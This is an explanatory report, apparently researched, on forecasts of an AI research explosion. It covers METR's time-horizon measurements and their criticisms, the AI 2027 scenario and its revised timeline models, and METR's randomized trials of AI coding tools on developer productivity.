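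When Tadepalli let all the inputs vary, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet, because efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations. The four estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

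Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it does not test the most common objection to an explosion, that limited compute would prevent it. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, which might make an explosion more likely. The capability estimate relies on 96 METR tasks, especially on how long they take people. If real AI research contains more very long projects than those tasks suggest, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of the research than the model estimates.

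## The lengthening of tasks that AI agents can finish

Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent usually works several times faster, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for five hours. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Within a year, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the whole technology world sometimes seemed fixated on the latest update to METR's graph.

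### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored by a program. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take people seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Rewriting a trading program to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

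1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for finishing and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The project collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, METR estimated the length.
2. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
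3. METR fits a curve for each model, p = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The fit chooses h and β.
4. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The curve reaches 80 percent at t = h/4^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Those figures imply that β was about 1 and that the model had roughly a one in five chance of finishing a four-hour task.

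METR then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. From 2019 to early 2025 the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 213 days. The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because if METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

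### The faster trend since 2024

Kwa and colleagues noticed that horizons had doubled about every 104 days among models released in 2024, but they had data on only a few models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its tests, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. METR also fixed or dropped tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The new tests lowered the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the recent trend steeper.

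| Models included | Doubling time, original tests | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using the old figures for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the choice of tests. People who think the methods behind reasoning models permanently changed the pace will use the recent models, while those who think the methods gave a one-off boost will expect a return to seven months. Kwa and colleagues considered both possibilities and thought that training models to act as agents was more likely to speed up the trend. Even so, in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, one of the paper's main authors still named the long-run doubling time of six to seven months as one of its most important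 results.

The faster pace has lasted so far. METR published new measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slightly slower than the 89 days in version 1.1 but nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend.

### The models that outran the tests

The table gives the horizon of leading models at 50 percent success. The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January release.

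| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
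| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Measured May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a working week | New, longer tasks |

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected time horizons as 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 for Opus 4.6.

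To place a model on the curve, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. By the time of Opus 4.6, it was running out of tasks that the model failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks in the tests that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. The few remaining tasks put almost no upper limit on its horizon. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

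When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements by adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that no program can score. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this release and is rougher than the earlier figures, because METR estimated most of the human completion times instead of measuring them.

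### Month-long tasks by 2027 or 2029

Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month because a new employee takes about that long to start being useful. The number of doublings needed is log₂(167/h), where h is the starting horizon in hours. The table gives this number for two starting points, o1's 39 minutes on the original tests and Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

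| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 8.0 | August 2029 | April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.8 | April 2028 | March 2027 |

Starting from o1, halving the doubling time brings month-long tasks forward by more than two years. The two dates in the last column are almost the same because horizons doubled every 3.3 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, which is about the halved time. Over the same period, the seven-month forecast moved 16 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra would need about two more doublings to reach a working month, which at 3.6 months each would happen in the first half of 2027.

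The doubling time affects the speed of what follows as well as these timelines. Going from day-long tasks to year-long ones takes about eight doublings, which is four years and eight months at the slower pace and two years and four months at the faster one. The faster pace would give governments and companies half as long to adapt.

Kwa and colleagues also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons would then reach a month sooner, so the doubling time could shorten again. An AI that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards if anyone builds such a system. The data up to March 2025 showed no such bend, and an exponential fitted them much better than a hyperbola. METR pointed out in a January note that the AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on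 how sharply the curve bends. Changing that assumption alone moves the model's forecast for full automation of coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### Forecasters who cited the trend

In August 2025, the trend was a reason to expect slower progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that far more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but METR measured GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, without a large jump.

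GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter under *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which the commenter read as showing four hours by the end of the year. In January, METR revised GPT-5's 50 percent horizon upward by more than half. A similar increase in the 80 percent horizon would have weakened the commenter's argument, but the horizon would still have been far below four hours.

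Six months later forecasters revised their views the other way because of the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40. After METR measured Opus 4.6 in February, she decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The November result of about a working week is near the top of her first range and well below her second guess. Her revision was about how capable AI would become within the year, and she did not attach a takeoff forecast to it.

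### Doubts about the measurements

METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has pointed out that if METR misjudged the length of the others, it could also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. Such an error would change the slope of the trend, because only the newest models can do the long tasks.

Two independent reanalyses appeared in late 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. In the extrapolation above, an error of that size moves the date by about four months if horizons double every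 3.5 months, and by about eight if they double every seven. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope of the trend.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder by the same amount. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' horizons passed through that easier range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, which probably makes the acceleration since 2024 look larger than it was. But this can't explain the later growth, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to almost five hours for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every four months.

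A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for work that someone has to rely on. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore safely give GPT-5 the first group if it knew in advance which tasks those were. METR usually replies that the 80 percent horizon has grown just as fast, but this is weaker support than it seems because METR derives both horizons from one curve with only two parameters. To measure a 99 percent horizon at all, METR would need about 300 varied and nearly flawless tasks of each length.

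### Clean tests and real work

Most of METR's tasks are about software. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer through its screen, as a person does. Software tasks are a reasonable place to look for signs of an AI takeoff driven by software research, but the horizons are weak evidence of when AI will transform the wider economy.

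Even within software, the tasks are tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. However, success rates had risen at much the same speed on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

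The people METR timed were also new to each task. On five real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that a colleague would accept. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. Companies can train models on anything a computer can check, so it is hard to design checkable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, as METR conceded in its January note.

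Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50 percent horizon of around three hours. METR reported a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, more than ten times as long. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tests.

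Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared real-work time horizons with METR's at 80 percent success. He put the real-work horizon at 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's scale would be 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that the gap was growing, as OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

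Part of that gap may come from how METR defines a task's length, since the researchers at OpenAI and Google know their projects and METR's contractors did not know theirs. Naam responds to several other criticisms, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would matter a great deal at an 80 percent success rate, because no agent can reach that rate if more than a fifth of the tasks have no solution. Neither point explains why the gap would grow, so the slower growth is his most important finding, though it covers only a few months at one company.

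### From long tasks to automated research

A horizon of a month or a year does not show that AI can run a research project. METR warns in its note that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Measuring that amount would require recording how long researchers spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work. The tests also involve no teamwork, so they do not show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project or would need a manager throughout.

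Cotra gives a reason the step might be shorter than it looks. Several people can't usefully divide the work of fixing one bug, but a month's work can be split into pieces, and a year's work nearly always can. If large projects are mostly bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could carry out projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than human teams do.

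In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. METR's November release tested that kind of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

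Models made some progress on the evaluation task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR still has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgement, which a forecast of fully automated research would need.

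## AI 2027 and its revisions up to August 2026

A few weeks after METR published its curve, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast the full automation of AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month from the unreliable agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

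### The scenario's milestones

In the story, OpenBrain's agents first take over programming. According to a forum summary of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-2 and Agent-3 models do most of the research by mid-2027 and make algorithms improve ten times faster, and the company then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the numbers behind the race in *Takeoff Forecast*.

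| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed-up of software progress | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best engineer at coding, 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every human engineer | March 2027 | 5 times | 4, with a 15 percent chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for the whole of AI research | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 |
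| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

The model divides each figure in the last column by a speed-up that rises from one milestone to the next. Nineteen years of human research would take less than four months if the speed-up rose from 25 to 250 times along the way. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The forecast measures takeoff from when AI automates coding, so it includes part of the approach to human-level AI as well as what follows.

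Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the figure of 19 years from cumulative research, measured in years of work at the field's 2025 pace. They assumed the total would reach 10 years by the time AI matched OpenBrain's median researcher and 15 by the time it matched the best one, a 1.5-fold increase. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so the total grows 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of about 19.

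The speed-ups are guesses, reached by different methods. If programming were fast and nearly free, a company could concentrate its chips on one project at a time, run smaller and better-designed experiments, and lose fewer of them to bugs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a range for each gain, multiplied them to get 5.8, and settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they considered too high. They preferred two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24, one of which started from the same five researchers' guesses that Forethought used. The speed-up of 5 is hard to rely on because they rejected the method behind it for the next milestone.

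Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what a 2,500-fold speed-up would require when experiments must run on a limited stock of chips. AI would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computation per experiment. The essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected most of the gain to come from research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The median guess of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by median researchers. The two forecasters also guessed that taste could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans. They saw no sharply diminishing returns among top researchers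 and no reason to think people are near the limits of intelligence, but neither point supports a particular figure.

### The most likely year and the median

The year 2027 was the authors' mode for AGI, the single year they considered most likely, though many readers took it as their central forecast. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, were all later. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

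The most likely year and the median differ because the distribution has a long tail. Progress could take decades longer than expected, but only a little less time. In Lifland's preferred model, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027, the median was December 2028, and the 80 percent interval ran past 2050.

In January 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with a new median and so greatly overstated the delay. Lifland corrected them in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and conceded that the group had not reported its old medians very prominently. The title *AI 2027* had also been closer to a central forecast when the group began its first draft in January 2024, because Kokotajlo's median was then 2027. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

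### How the original timelines models worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways, with help from forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Their simpler model extended METR's trend:

1. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success, and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.
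2. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45 percent that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent that each would take longer.
3. The simulation ran until the horizon reached the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median for that level was 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks.
4. It added time to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted the time by which companies' internal models lead their public ones.
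5. It shortened the result because AI would already be speeding up research on the way.

The second model started from the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. It then added time for gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as very large codebases and tasks without a score to check against. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps added up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, before counting any speed-up from AI.

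FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. They expected AI to need 18 months to learn to work without outside feedback, where Lifland expected 6, and 11 months to handle large codebases, where he expected 3. Their best evidence was that AI agents on RE-Bench had consulted the scoring program about ten times as often as human experts. They also expected a slower takeoff. Their median was about seven months for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's, and a year for the next step, more than three times theirs.

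### titotal's critique and the replies

The scenario's website had attracted almost a million visitors by the time a computational physicist read the code behind the timelines. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected mainly to the curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

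T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / 0.1 = 10T

With an initial doubling time T of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder in the simulation was still mid-2026.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself thought AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the second simulation, which used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from either model.

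AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepts several of these points. The group paid titotal $500 and traced the poor backward fit to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace of research by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. Together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, the fix moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

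The group defended the accelerating curve and said it should have given the curve a probability above 45 percent. It argued, as METR had, that the trend must bend upwards at some point before AI can match people on tasks of every length. It added that long projects depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project may need little more to handle a two-year one. It answered the objection about nanoseconds by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

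These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show when. Lifland compared the curve with his own sense of how much harder longer coding projects are, and found it too steep for short tasks relative to long ones. titotal made the same point with data, by fitting two three-parameter curves to METR's results. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also drew six possible futures, with superhuman coders arriving within a year, within ten years or never. In the two fastest, one of which used Jurkovic's median settings, AI would have reached his six-week threshold by mid-2026. It did not. The models that METR tested in early 2026 stayed closest to a third curve, which continues the pace of 2024 and 2025.

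### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both models with one that covers timelines and takeoff together. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces milestones that no longer require AI to be 30 times faster than people and 30 times more numerous:

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding. Using 5 percent of the company's computation and no human coders, it would get as much done as the human coders would without AI.
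- A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the company's best researcher in research taste, which makes all its human researchers unnecessary.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could do 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. The group treats this as its definition of AGI.

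With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth in time horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if it stayed constant. The new model put it in December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three years later than the second. About two of the five years came from a smaller speed-up before full automation. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although improvements get harder to find. Another year came from changed estimates, mostly about the time horizon, one from slower growth in chips and staff, and one from counting the computation that experiments need. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

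The group also came to expect a slower takeoff. In the new model, whether better research taste can sustain acceleration without more chips or better coding depends on how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than median ones, how fast AI gains taste, and how fast ideas get harder to find. In the April 2025 model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 70 percent as long as the one before, which corresponds to returns to research well above Forethought's median of 1.2. In the new model's median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, mainly because the group now estimated AI's gains in taste from how fast it had moved through the human range on other skills. Doublings still got faster in 38 percent of simulations.

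Growth in the chip supply makes up for part of this, so the new model gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Lifland raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He also doubted its prediction that takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier. He argued that if automation came late, companies would have far more chips, so takeoff might be extremely fast.

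METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR built the simpler model partly because the larger one's dates depend heavily on how sharply time horizons accelerate.

### The forecasts in order

The table gives each forecaster's overall judgement, including adjustments for what the models leave out.

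| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2030 |
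| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
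| August 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |

Lifland changed his forecast in July 2025 because of the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He changed it again in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and in November said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Neither gave a new takeoff estimate until the December model.

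### Shorter timelines again in 2026

In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that METR's trend would slow within a year or two, and said he would shorten his timelines if it didn't. The trend kept its pace, and according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

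Their main reason was METR's revised tests and the results of new models, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time, so perhaps a third of his revision came from lowering this requirement. The group also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

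The estimated speed of takeoff changed much less than the estimated dates. Kokotajlo adjusted his takeoff settings slightly, which made the forecast takeoff a little faster. The medians for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between them hardly changed.

### The August 2026 update

Kokotajlo had said in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, than time horizons. The group did so in August and added a third method based on revenue.

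The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

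This removes much of the old disagreement about the endpoint. In 2025 Lifland's 80 percent range for the time horizon of a superhuman coder ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of nearly 14 doublings. Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than one doubling. The starting value is now the weak point. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was an underestimate. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey. If the true uplift were 1.2, the same calculation would give a date about a year later.

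For the revenue method, the group noted that the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and guessed what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have unconsciously biased it. In a separate check, the group compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, up from about 65 percent in April. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group's dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so they are not strictly comparable with some of the earlier ones.

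In August, the forecast dates moved slightly earlier, but the modeled takeoff became slower. The group added the time it takes to train a new AI model before a better algorithm can help with research, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland partly offset this in his own settings because early results from an unpublished test suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than he had assumed.

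By then Kokotajlo and Lifland again expected automated coding around 2028 and 2030 respectively, close to their April 2025 dates, though the new milestone, the Automated Coder, was somewhat easier than the earlier superhuman coder. Lifland still expected a longer gap between automated coding and AGI than he had at first. In April 2025 his median for AGI was one year after his median for the superhuman coder, and a year later it was about three years after his median for the Automated Coder.

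## The turn toward slower expectations in 2025

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland were among many people who moved their predicted dates later. That July, Lifland's reasons included evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and METR had just published the most striking example. A disappointing model launch and the doubts of two well-known commentators also led people to expect slower progress. One of the commentators changed his mind within months, and the other in the second half of 2026.

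### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to carry on with their normal work maintaining large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether to allow AI. When they allowed it, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

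The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent. The measured labour uplift, or speed-up factor, was about 0.84, compared with the 1.25 the programmers believed.

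Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about when AI would help. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, so they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's work.

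The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the true effect could have been tiny. The trial also tested AI on work where it was likely to help least. Becker and colleagues said their results were consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and much of the code that AI researchers write for quick experiments is closer to that kind of work. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for a task but left out documentation and tests. The trial was therefore weak evidence about research inside AI companies, even in 2025, but much stronger evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

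### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Implied labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same people | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 1.22 |
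| Late 2025, 47 new people | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 1.04 |

Both later confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates understate the speedup from AI because many programmers by then did not want to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

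Leaving out such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All the work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, an uplift of 1.8. If the programmer submits only the short tasks, the trial measures an uplift of 1. METR believed this affected only a minority of people and tasks, which would limit the error. It had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

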